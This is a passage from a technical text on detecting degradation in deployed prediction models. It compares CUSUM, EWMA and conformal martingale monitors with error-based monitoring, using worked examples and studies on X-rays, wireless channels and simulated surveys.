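The number of checks since C⁺ was last zero gives a rough estimate of when a change began, which helps in choosing data for an update, but the estimate can be far off. In the chapter's simulated example, the mean rises after the seventh reading and the CUSUM signals at the twelfth. By then C⁺ has been above zero for 11 checks, although the change began only five checks ago.

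Neither chart is designed to detect a change in scatter. For that, the chapter uses (√|y| − 0.822)/0.349, which has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 when nothing has changed. When the standard deviation of the readings rises by 32%, a CUSUM of this quantity takes 34 checks to detect the change, while a chart of its individual values takes 158.

### The price of fewer false alarms

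With any of these charts, wider limits mean fewer false alarms but later detection. Averaging makes the added delay much smaller. In SAS's table, widening the limits of an EWMA with λ = 0.1 from 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations raises the average number of checks before a false alarm from 223 to 4,106, and the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 8.8 checks to 14.8. On single readings, the same widening raises the average number of checks before a false alarm from 81 to 2,149 and the delay from 15 checks to 161.

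Charts that accumulate evidence also accumulate small errors in the reference values. *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008) reports that raising the variance of the readings from 1 to 1.1 cut the average run length of an EWMA for small shifts from 500 checks to 215. (The size of the drop suggests that the standard deviation, not the variance, rose by 10%.)

The textbook chapter therefore widens the limits when the mean and standard deviation are estimates. With 100 reference readings and λ = 0.2, the limits must move from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations to give 90% confidence that the average run length is at least 465. The chapter calls the extra delay slight, but SAS's table suggests that the delay in detecting a one-sigma shift grows from about 10 checks to about 15 if the estimates are accurate.

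### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm only after several consecutive readings exceed the limit. If each independent check has a chance p of exceeding the limit when nothing has changed, the average number of checks until r exceedances in a row is

(1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p) · pʳ)

An earlier example allowed each chart one false alarm every 60 days, which required p = 0.0058% when a single reading could raise an alarm. If an alarm requires three readings in a row over the limit, p can be 3.9%, which can be estimated reasonably well from a few hundred independent readings. For one latent variable, the T² limit falls from 16.2 to 4.3. The average delay in detecting a lasting shift of two standard deviations falls from 46 checks to 16, although detecting a very large shift now takes at least three checks instead of one. An EWMA with λ = 0.25 and about the same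 false alarm rate would detect the two-standard-deviation shift in five or six checks on average. The rule's main advantages are its simplicity and its resistance to isolated bad readings.

Waiting for three exceedances in a row reduces false alarms much less when successive readings are positively correlated. If readings are independent and each has a 3.9% chance of exceeding the limit, about one check in 17,000 completes three exceedances in a row. With a check every five minutes, that is one false alarm every 60 days. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 58% after a reading above it, and about one check in 70 completes three in a row. These checks cluster, so separate false alarms start about every 200 checks, or more than once a day. Checking less often helps, as does setting the limit with a block bootstrap.

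The same figures apply to an EWMA with λ = 0.1 even when the readings are independent, because successive averages have a correlation of 0.9. Montana State University warns against applying run rules to EWMA charts for this reason.

Some run rules add a new alarm condition instead of making the existing one stricter. A common one raises an alarm after seven readings in a row on the same side of the mean. Independent readings produce such a run every 127 checks on average, so adding this rule to a Shewhart chart greatly increases its false alarms.

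*A Change Point Detection Integrated Remaining Useful Life Estimation Model* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a stricter rule to simulated records of jet engines run to failure. Under this rule, wear starts at the first reading after which T² or SPE stays above its limit until the end of the record. This works for labelling old records, but a live chart has no known end, so an engineer has to require that the statistic stay above its limit for a fixed number of checks instead.

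### Tests that stay valid at every check

A chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. Repeating an ordinary statistical test has the same problem. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) simulated a model whose accuracy stayed at 90% and repeated a t-test at the 5% level as results came in. In about 80% of the runs, at least one test wrongly indicated a change.

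A test martingale avoids this by turning the evidence into a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets at every check that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. Under no change, the expected wealth after the next check equals the present wealth, whatever has happened so far. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, and that this happens with probability q. These runs contribute at least 100q to the expected wealth, which cannot exceed 1, so q is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality:

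P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Raising an alarm only when the wealth reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, even over an unlimited number of checks.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, apply this to deployed models with conformal test martingales. They give every case a score, such as the prediction error or the distance from the nearest training input. The p-value of a new case is the share of all scores so far that are stranger than its own, with ties broken at random. If large scores count as strange and the new score is the tenth-largest of 1,000, the p-value lies between 0.009 and 0.010.

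If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler then multiplies the wealth by a betting function of each p-value. *Betting on Moments* (2026) gives the requirements: the function must never be negative, and its integral from 0 to 1 must be 1. Vovk and colleagues use

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1

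With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The strategy starts by splitting the wealth equally among the three values of ε, then reallocates 1% of it at every step.

The guarantee delays detection. If the scores follow a bell curve and shift by one standard deviation, the part of the wealth bet in the right direction grows by about 22% per check and takes about 30 checks to reach 100 from a fresh start. The CUSUM above takes about 10 checks, but it raises a false alarm every 465 checks on average.

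Detection takes longer the later a change occurs, because a typical gambler slowly loses money until then. Vovk and colleagues simulated a million checks without a change and found a median final wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. After 10,000 checks without a change, the wealth is typically about 10⁻¹⁷. It then has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹ to reach 100, and the delay for the one-sigma shift becomes about 225 checks.

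They compare the present wealth Sₙ with its earlier values. The CUSUM version uses the largest ratio Sₙ/Sᵢ over all earlier checks i, and the Shiryaev–Roberts version uses the sum of these ratios. With either version, raising an alarm when the statistic exceeds c gives an average run length of at least c under no change, which is a weaker guarantee than Ville's. For a planned lifetime of a million checks, they also propose raising an alarm at check n when the largest ratio exceeds 4n. In their simulations, this keeps the chance of any false alarm during that lifetime below 1%. After 10,000 quiet checks, the delay in the example is about 60 checks instead of 225.

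In software, the wealth itself soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, which happened before the 200,000th check in their simulation. Updating the ratio directly avoids this:

γₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) · max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

In a test on real data, models trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines received 1,000 more white wines and then red ones. With a neural network and an alarm set to go off when the wealth reached 100, the median delay was 55 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 88 when it was the absolute error. It was 29 when the score was the distance from the nearest training input, but that score would also respond to harmless changes in the inputs. The switch from white to red wine is abrupt and large, so these delays give little indication of how long it would take to detect slow wear.

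Correlated plant readings violate exchangeability even when the plant is healthy, so the wealth can grow without any real change. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in shuffled batches, which removes the order within a batch but leaves any dependence between batches.

*Testing exchangeability* (2021) adds that the decision to stop may depend only on the p-values, not the raw data. The fixed alarm at 100 remains valid even if this rule is broken, because Ville's inequality covers all checks at once. Breaking the rule matters if an engineer notices something odd in the raw data, looks up the wealth at that moment and treats a value of, say, 20 as strong evidence.

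### Adapting to mild input shifts

A conformal test martingale raises an alarm at any detectable departure from exchangeability, including harmless input shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces alarms from harmless shifts by weighting each reference score by how much more common its inputs have become. Suppose 10% of the reference data came from high load, where 20% of the prediction errors exceed 2, and elsewhere only 1% do. If the plant now runs only at high load, an error of 2 has an unweighted p-value of about 0.03, and errors this large would occur often enough to raise an alarm eventually. The weighted p-value is 0.2, which is ordinary for high load.

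The system starts with equal weights and runs another martingale on the inputs alone. When this input martingale crosses a threshold, the system starts training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from reference inputs, and uses the classifier's output to set the weights. An alarm from the main martingale then means that either the relation between inputs and outcome has changed or the inputs have moved too far for weighting to correct. The main martingale needs outcomes because its scores are prediction errors.

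In a test on medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, although the model's prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of the outcomes. The weighted martingale did not. On images with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised an alarm for severe changes but not for mild or moderate ones.

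Weighting made almost no difference to the delay in detecting concept shifts on three datasets. The table shows the average number of cases until an alarm. The anytime false alarm rate was set at 1% for the wealth and tracking methods, and the average run length was set at 20,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The tracking method directly tests whether the prediction intervals miss the outcome too often.

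| Dataset | Weighted wealth | Unweighted wealth | Tracking interval misses | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 |

Here, bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes the detection delay 13% to 22% longer than bounding the average run length does, and the difference would grow after a long quiet period. The tracking method is slower partly because it uses only whether each interval missed, while the martingales use the size of every error.

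The bound for the weighted version holds only if the weights are exactly right. Prinster and colleagues estimate them with a classifier, so small errors in the weights could eventually cause an alarm. They also corrected their theorem to add a missing condition, that each new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many autocorrelated plant readings.

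Ville's inequality limits only the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. It does not limit the detection delay, guarantee that a real change is detected, or ensure that any change that triggers an alarm is large enough to matter.

### Testing for a change that matters

With enough data, a test can detect any change, however small. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%, the drop reaches three standard errors after about 430,000 outcomes. An online service with a million outcomes a day could detect it within hours, but a plant with four laboratory results a day would need almost 300 years. Whether a standard test raises an alarm therefore depends as much on the amount of data as on how much harm the change does.

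Heinrichs instead tests whether the quality of a model has moved from its baseline μ₀ by more than a tolerated amount Δ. The procedure smooths the measured quality over time and raises an alarm when

|smoothed quality − μ₀| > Δ + margin

The margin allows for noise, the number of times the test is repeated, and autocorrelation. Autocorrelation widens the margin by a factor of 2.4 if successive quality measurements have a correlation of 0.7 and the correlation decays geometrically as measurements get further apart. The rule also raises an alarm when quality improves by more than Δ, since an unexplained improvement may be worth investigating.

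In the simulation where repeated t-tests gave false alarms in 80% of runs, the new scheme kept its false alarm rate below the 5% target. When the tolerance Δ was above zero, a t-test with a Bonferroni-style correction performed similarly to the new scheme in several settings but was less able to detect changes just above Δ in others. For a tolerance of zero, Heinrichs recommends a CUSUM test. The further experiments used real classifiers but drew their data from two simulated normal distributions, although the paper describes these experiments as using real data.

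A CUSUM chart can approximate a test with a tolerance. The sum tends to fall back to zero if a lasting shift is smaller than k, and keeps growing if the shift is larger. An engineer can therefore set k to the largest tolerable shift and raise h until false alarms at that shift are rare enough. The delay for a larger shift δ is then roughly h/(δ − k), so a shift barely above the tolerance takes a very long time to detect.

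This long delay for borderline shifts is unavoidable, because telling a change just above the tolerance from one just below it takes a lot of data. Heinrichs's guarantee covers a fixed monitoring period. Extending it indefinitely means giving later times less weight, which makes the test less sensitive the longer it runs.

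## When the charts miss real degradation

The charts so far detect changes in a model's inputs, at a false alarm rate the engineer chooses. Drift in the inputs correlates only weakly with the actual loss of performance, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as common practice to treat an alarm as evidence that the model has become worse, and the absence of one as evidence that it still works.

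The two-sensor example shows how both conclusions can fail. Suppose the outcome equals the latent variable t plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model predicts t. Its root mean squared error is 0.20. Then something in the process weakens, and the outcome follows only half of t. The sensors behave exactly as before, so T² and SPE keep their distributions, and each still exceeds its limit on 1% of readings. But the prediction error is now −0.5t plus the noise, and t has a variance of 1.9, so the root mean squared error becomes

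√(0.25 × 1.9 + 0.04) = 0.72

The error has more than tripled. Tighter limits, a CUSUM or a longer window would not detect the change, because it does not show up in the sensor readings.

If the old relation is restored and the plant settles around the reading (3, 3) with its usual scatter, T² exceeds its limit on 69% of readings, so an alarm comes almost at once. But the outcome still equals t plus noise, and the error is still 0.20. An engineer who trusted these charts would keep the broken model from the earlier case and might replace this one, which still works.

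### A limit on every monitor of inputs

The example generalises. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a bound on how well any monitor can detect a change when it uses only the inputs. The proof is short. Let P₀ be the distribution of a window of inputs before the change and P₁ the distribution afterwards, and let A be the set of windows that trigger an alarm. The balanced accuracy of the monitor is the average of two rates, the share of changed windows that trigger an alarm and the share of unchanged windows that do not:

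balanced accuracy = ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] ≤ ½(1 + d)

Here d is the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of windows under the two distributions. Guessing has a balanced accuracy of ½. Rearranging the bound shows that the detection rate is at most the false alarm rate plus d. If the inputs do not change, d is zero and the monitor alarms as often on a degraded model as on a healthy one.

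When a latent variable shifts by half a standard deviation, d is 0.20 for a single reading and 0.99 for a window of 100 independent readings, so a long window can detect the shift almost perfectly. When the slope halves in the two-sensor example, d is zero no matter how long the window is.

Sanderink states the theorem for scores from a model that predicts errors, but the argument applies to any score computed from the inputs alone. That includes T², SPE, MMD and the other feature distances, a CUSUM of any of these, the model's own confidence, and the disagreement between several fixed models.

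The condition d = 0 is strict because it requires the distribution of the whole window to stay the same. If each reading varies as before but successive readings become more strongly correlated, a monitor of sequences could detect the change. A concept shift in a plant may also reach the inputs eventually, because operators change the flows and temperatures when they receive poor laboratory results, but by then those results have already revealed the problem.

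Sanderink checked the bound on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. Averaging the predicted errors over 10,000 images gave an AUROC of 0.955 for damaged images. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, because identical images produce identical scores.

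A test on share prices is more informative, because nobody designed the shift. One model ranked up to 100 US stocks linked to AI, and a second predicted how far wrong each stock's rank would be. These predictions were somewhat useful for individual stocks, but when summarised over all stocks, they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for identifying days when the whole ranking failed. An index based on how well earlier rankings had performed reached 0.72. These results come from one set of stocks and a simulation on historical data.

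### Rising error and the need for a new model

Measured error is a much better guide than the inputs to whether a new model would help, but it is not always enough. Suppose the noise in the two-sensor example doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the outcome still follows t. The model's error doubles, but no refit can reduce it. Error can also stay the same when a refit would help. Suppose the noise starts at 0.72, then falls to 0.2 while the slope halves. The model's error stays at 0.72, although a refitted model would now reach 0.20.

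Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* when a model's error reliably indicates whether retraining would help. If the lowest achievable error stays constant, and the training method finds the best model when it has enough data, then the old model's error rises exactly when retraining on new data would give a better one. If the lowest achievable error changes, the old model's error can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would.

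An input shift alone can make a different model optimal, depending on how flexible the model is. A decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method can represent the relation everywhere, so a change in the inputs gives no reason to discard what it learned earlier. A linear model approximates a curved relation only in the region where it has data. For example, a straight line fitted to Y = X² between 0 and 2 predicts badly near 4, although the relation has not changed.

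They applied input shifts and concept shifts separately to eleven datasets and eight types of classifier, repeating each test 1,000 times. Both kinds of shift reduced accuracy in almost every case, so input shifts are not harmless in general. They created the input shifts by dividing the input space with a random decision tree, which probably produces a more severe shift than a plant's move to a slightly higher load.

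### Assumptions that let inputs reveal error

An engineer can estimate error from inputs alone if the relation between inputs and outcome has not changed and the reference data cover the new inputs well. Past outcomes then give the expected squared error r(x) for each kind of input, and the estimate for the present is its average over the n new inputs:

estimated mean squared error = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ)

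For the straight line fitted to Y = X², this method would correctly predict a smaller error when X settles near 1.6. It could not estimate the error when X settles near 4, where there are no reference outcomes.

Sanderink gives a more general set of conditions. The distribution of the inputs has to differ between good and bad conditions. The predicted error has to match the true average error in each condition, apart from a constant offset. Finally, the scores within a window have to be nearly uncorrelated, because the variance of an average of n scores is

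σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one score and ρ the average correlation between two of them. With ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.46σ, and 10,000 scores only reduce it to 0.45σ. Independent scores would give 0.1σ and 0.01σ. The stocks in Sanderink's test moved together, so adding more of them would have helped little.

Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm any of these conditions, or the assumption behind *Learning to Test*. A concept shift makes r(x) wrong without any sign in the readings. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines monitoring for risk decisions such as those whose outcomes arrive late, therefore treats feature drift as evidence of whether the model is running on the kind of data it was built for, but not as evidence of reliability.

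### Changes in the inputs that still go unnoticed

A monitor can miss a harmful change even when the change moves the inputs. One cause is reducing many features to a few, which discards directions that only a chart of the residual covers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on the 1,024 internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers, kept 64 components and tested for shift with MMD. When they moved the features in directions outside those 64 components, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six tests. They had chosen directions that also left the classifiers' outputs unchanged, so these changes were harmless, but the monitor would also have missed a harmful change confined to the discarded directions.

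Badea and colleagues also produced a case in which a feature monitor missed real degradation. In two further networks, they changed the features by the smallest amount that would add a fixed offset to every output. The larger offsets worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers, coded 0 or 1. An output monitor raised an alarm for all four of the larger offsets, but the feature monitor raised none because the changes to the features were small compared with their ordinary variation.

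Charts can also miss degradation in a small subgroup, because each window averages it with all the other readings. Suppose 5% of a plant's readings come from one product grade, and for that grade a latent variable moves by one standard deviation and the root mean squared error rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The mean over all readings moves by only 0.05 standard deviations, which takes about 3,600 independent readings, or 150 days of hourly readings, to reach three standard errors. The overall error rises only from 0.20 to 0.30. A separate chart for the grade would need about nine of its own readings, which arrive in roughly a week.

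An adaptive baseline hides slow degradation, just as comparing neighbouring windows does. If a latent variable drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per check and the baseline is an EWMA of earlier readings with λ = 0.05, the baseline trails the variable by only 0.2 standard deviations. With three-sigma limits, the alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.32%, which is too small a change to notice. A second chart with a fixed reference mean would detect the drift, but it would also raise alarms for harmless seasonal changes.

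### Wireless channel estimators

The most direct comparison of input monitoring with error monitoring comes from mobile networks. A base station has to estimate the radio channel, which is how a phone's signal changes on its way to the station's antennas. The phone therefore sends pilots, symbols that the base station knows in advance. Comparing a received pilot with the known symbol gives a noisy observation of the channel at one time and frequency, and a neural network can estimate the rest. Nobody knows the true channel in operation, so the estimates can't be checked against it.

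Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, get around this by hiding some of the pilots. For each monitored slot, the network estimates the channel from 18 of 24 groups of pilots, and the monitor compares its estimates with the noisy observations at the other six. If h is the true channel, ĥ the estimate and n the noise in the observation, with variance σ², then on average

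|ĥ − (h + n)|² = |ĥ − h|² + σ²

because the noise in a hidden pilot is independent of an estimate that did not use it. Subtracting σ², which the base station can measure where no phone is transmitting, leaves the network's own error.

The simulations compared this monitor with two drift detectors, one for the network's internal features and one for its inputs, on ten types of radio channel at 13 noise levels. All three monitors had a 5% false alarm rate on one reference channel type. A condition counted as harmful if the network's error was at least 1.5 times its error on the reference type at the same noise level, and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times as large. The last column of the table is calculated for the case where one window in ten is harmful and the rest are benign.

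| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows | Share of alarms that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% | 50% |
| Drift in internal features | 58% | 34% | 16% |
| Drift in inputs | 38% | 31% | 12% |

Alarms raised at random would coincide with harmful drift 10% of the time, so an input-drift alarm gives almost no information about whether the network has gotten worse.

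Averaging each statistic over five windows helped the error monitor but not the drift detectors in Darabi and colleagues' tests. The error monitor flagged 96% of harmful windows and 8% of benign ones, while the drift detectors' alarm rates on benign windows rose to 60% for features and 53% for inputs. Averaging makes any real change easier to detect, and most of the benign channel types differed from the reference type.

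The feature detector flagged 59% of windows from a channel type absent from the training data, although the error there was within 10% of normal, but it missed the degradation caused by fast-moving phones. The input detector flagged 43% of windows from another harmless channel type and only 13% from one with severe errors. The harm from a given shift also depended on the noise level. For phones moving at 60 km/h, the error was 1.2 times the reference at the highest noise level and 2.7 times at the lowest, because strong noise masks the additional error.

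Darabi and colleagues used each monitor to decide when to switch from the neural network to a conventional estimator. With the drift detector for internal features, the error was at worst 21.3 decibels above that of the better estimator, or about 135 times as large. With the hidden pilots, the largest gap was below 1.3 decibels, a factor of 1.35.

The comparison somewhat favours the hidden pilots, because they measure the same kind of error that defines harm. All results are simulated, the condition map comes from a single training run, and each window used a newly placed phone, whereas a real phone stays connected for many windows. The alarm limits were set to give a 5% false alarm rate on only one channel type, so some benign alarms occurred because the limits were not set for the other types.

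A direct estimate of error can mislead if it measures the wrong kind of error. On a schedule of changing channels, choosing between a neural network and a conventional estimator by the smaller channel error led to decoding failures in 33% to 39% of data blocks, compared with 16% to 17% when the conventional estimator was always used. The neural network's errors were smaller on average but lay in the direction that hurts the decoder most. Choosing by the error in that direction reduced the failures to 19% to 20%.

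### A weakened link in a simulated survey

A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged is easy to specify but hard to find in real data, because old records seldom show why a model failed. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) constructed one from a real survey on mental health among technology workers. They trained a classifier to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. They then fitted a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates each variable from its presumed causes, and used it to produce artificial respondents.

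The strongest predictor of seeking treatment was whether a condition interfered with the person's work. Lafrance and colleagues weakened this effect in 20 steps, up to 50%, as might happen if people came to see professional help as out of reach. Each step had 500 artificial respondents. Precision, the share of predicted treatment-seekers who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

None of the usual monitors gave a useful alarm. The reconstruction error of a five-component PCA model, which is the idea behind SPE, stayed between 0.200 and 0.211 and never reached its limit of three standard deviations above the mean. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no change at any step in the input that lost its effect. A third monitor raised an alarm if the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, exceeded 0.1 for any of the 22 inputs. It did so at 14 of the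 21 steps, including the start. Lafrance and colleagues call these alarms sporadic, which understates how often they occurred on unchanged inputs. The cause was a fixed threshold applied to many variables and small samples, as with the PSI alarms in Singh's test.

The design kept the inputs the same, so the absence of alarms from the other monitors confirms the bound above without adding to it. The simulation is more useful for showing how large a shift the classifier can tolerate. Precision fell below 0.70, the minimum chosen as acceptable, when the link had weakened by about 35%. Across 50 repetitions, the 95% range for this breaking point was 21% to 44%. Halving the effect of each of the next four most important inputs did not push precision below 0.70, so only one of the five relations needed monitoring.

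Outcomes would have revealed the problem only if they came quickly. A detector set to alarm when precision dropped by more than 0.05 first alarmed at step 6 when outcomes were immediate and at step 10 when they were delayed by one week. When they were delayed by one month, it raised no alarm during the simulation, which represented about 33 days of use.

### Chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) had earlier noticed the gap between drift and performance in hospital data, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, using a classifier that predicted 14 findings from each image. To detect drift, they applied MMD to features from an autoencoder, the classifier's outputs, and both together.

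COVID-19 changed the images in ways that were obvious to radiologists. The combined test detected the change after some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly moved. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor way to detect drift, and they recommend re-evaluating the classifier when a drift alarm goes off. The same result also suggests that a drift alarm is an unreliable sign of lost performance.

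It is hard to tell how harmless the change was. Kore and colleagues used an automatic text reader to extract the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected that reader too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a problem with one of them. When the researchers varied the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more.

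Their other tests show how much a shift detector depends on the amount of data. They replaced part of a set of images with images of male patients only. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the set. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. Replacing 5% of the images with images from patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, but detecting a shift toward patients over 65 required replacing 30%. This is partly because young adults were 6% of the patients, so the replacement nearly doubled their share, whereas patients over 65 already made up 62%. Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because Kore and colleagues found the reverse pattern for inpatients and outpatients. They leave the cause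 open.

Badea and colleagues tested the same question more cleanly in October 2026. They altered the internal features of two X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of five of the outputs raised none. The alarms were correct, since the features had changed, but the change did not affect the classifiers' predictions.

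They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur, rotation and lower resolution at three levels of severity. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. In the median case, about 87% of the change in the features lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

Badea and colleagues tested which signals track harm by using each one to predict the increase in Brier score for types of alteration left out of the fitting. Predictions from the average change in the output probabilities had an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average harm from the other alterations. The feature signals did no better than that guess. When they measured harm by AUROC or by F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, the order reversed and a feature signal did best. The output monitor therefore tracks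 one kind of harm, and it does so partly because the Brier score is computed from the same probabilities.

The two classifiers were weak on these images, with average AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 the researchers required in advance. Two other networks, which each scored 0.77, showed the same pattern, in which the features changed but the outputs did not. The artificial alterations only roughly approximate what happens when a hospital replaces a scanner.

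### A trial for one's own monitor

An engineer can measure these weaknesses in a trial before relying on a monitor. The trial needs past inputs with known outcomes, the deployed version of the model, and the charts with their limits fixed as they would be in operation.

The first step is to choose δ, the tolerance that defines a harmful shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold. Leaving a gap between two thresholds also helps, as Darabi and colleagues did between 1.2 and 1.5 times the normal error, because noise determines which side of a single threshold a borderline window falls on.

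The engineer then replays records collected after the reference data, in their original order, and notes every alarm. The known outcomes show which stretches were harmful. Replay is the most realistic part of the trial and includes plenty of harmless changes, such as seasons and load changes. It usually includes too few harmful stretches to give a reliable detection rate, so the engineer has to create more.

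To inject a concept shift, the engineer leaves the inputs alone and changes the recorded outcomes, for instance by reducing one input's effect in steps until the error exceeds the tolerance. Charts of the inputs should then alarm at their normal false alarm rate, and any other result means the trial contains a mistake. Other harmful changes worth injecting are an offset in one sensor, an offset shared by several sensors, a change confined to one operating condition, and a slow ramp.

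Shuffling an input's values is the easiest way to damage a model in a trial, but it would make the charts look better than they are. It breaks the correlations between inputs, and an SPE chart is designed to detect such breaks. Shuffling can also do more damage than weakening an input's effect. In the test by Lafrance and colleagues, completely shuffling the strongest predictor reduced precision to 0.55, while halving its effect reduced it to 0.69.

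The trial needs harmless shifts of a similar size, because otherwise a monitor that alarms at everything would look excellent. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) includes such shifts for models that predict from tables of data. One simulation rotates the boundary between two classes, which makes the model worse, or moves the inputs along the boundary, which doesn't. It matches the two changes by how far the features move. The paper's proposed detector was the only one compared that alarmed at harmful shifts and stayed silent at harmless ones on most datasets. It still raised false alarms on some harmless shifts, and the paper describes this performance as the realistic ceiling for a monitor that has no outcome data.

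For the two-sensor model, simple formulas can replace the simulations. The table assumes that readings are independent and that there is one T² chart and one SPE chart, each with a 1% limit. The last column gives the average number of readings until either chart raises an alarm.

| Change | Typical error | T² alarms | SPE alarms | Readings until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1% | 1% | 50 |
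| Outcome follows half of t | 0.72 | 1% | 1% | 50 |
| Both sensors read 0.5 too high | 0.73 | 2% | 1% | 33 |
| Sensor 1 reads 1 too high | 0.73 | 2% | 37% | 2.6 |
| Plant moves to around (3, 3) | 0.20 | 69% | 1% | 1.4 |
| Sensor 1 reads 0.5 too high, sensor 2 reads 0.5 too low | 0.20 | 1% | 37% | 2.7 |

Three of the changes raise the error by about the same amount, but the charts detect only one of them quickly. The two harmless changes trigger alarms within three readings. The average alarm rate over the harmful changes would depend on which ones the engineer included, so the rate for each kind of change should be reported separately.

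The first row shows that the charts raise an alarm after 50 readings even when nothing has changed, so an alarm 50 readings after the slope halves is a false alarm that happens to follow a real change. The 33-reading delay for the shared offset is barely better. An EWMA of the latent variable would help with the offset, which moves t by half a standard deviation, but would do nothing for the halved slope.

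Charts that accumulate evidence have inertia, so their detection delay varies with when the change starts. The engineer should therefore start the injected change at many points in the record. Runs that end without an alarm count as incomplete delays, as in the run-length estimate by Forcina and colleagues.

The number of independent episodes limits how precise any of these rates can be. Badea and colleagues had 2 alarms in 30 windows without a shift, which is consistent with an underlying false alarm rate between 0.8% and 22%. A thousand overlapping windows from the same week provide much less information than a thousand independent ones.

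Finally, the engineer can compare each delay with the time an error chart would take. If laboratory results arrive every six hours and eight of them reveal a shared sensor offset, the error chart would take 48 hours. With hourly readings, the T² and SPE charts in the table would take about 33 hours on average, but they would raise false alarms almost as often.

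## Checking predictions against known outcomes

Only known outcomes can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The simplest way to use them is to chart the prediction error e, the outcome minus the prediction, with an EWMA or a CUSUM. A chart of e detects a lasting offset, and a chart of e² detects errors that have grown in either direction. As with SPE, the control limits should come from cases not used to fit the model.

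Both charts miss some changes. When the slope halves in the two-sensor example, the model predicts too high for readings above the mean and too low for readings below it. These errors cancel, so the average of e stays at zero. Squared errors can't cancel, but their average can stay the same, as in the earlier example where the noise falls while the slope halves. A classifier's error rate can also stay the same when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a classifier used to miss a defect in 5% of cases and raise a false alarm in another 5%, and now misses a defect in 9% of cases and raises a false alarm in 1%. Its error rate is 10% both times, although a different threshold might now work better.

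The table shows how far several changes move the averages of e, e² and e·t (the error multiplied by the latent variable), in standard deviations of a single value.

| Change | e | e² | e·t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors read 0.5 too high | −3.5 | 8.8 | −1.8 |
| Slope falls by half | 0 | 8.4 | −3.4 |
| Slope falls by a tenth | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Slope falls by half, noise falls from 0.72 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
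| Noise doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

The average of e·t shifts from zero in every row where a refit would help, and stays at zero in the last row, where a refit would not. The shift is proportional to the change in slope, while the shift in e² is proportional to the square of that change. When the slope falls by a tenth, e² therefore needs about four times as many outcomes to provide the same evidence. Once the slope has changed by more than about a fifth, e² is more sensitive, so it makes sense to chart both.

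### Charting the gradient

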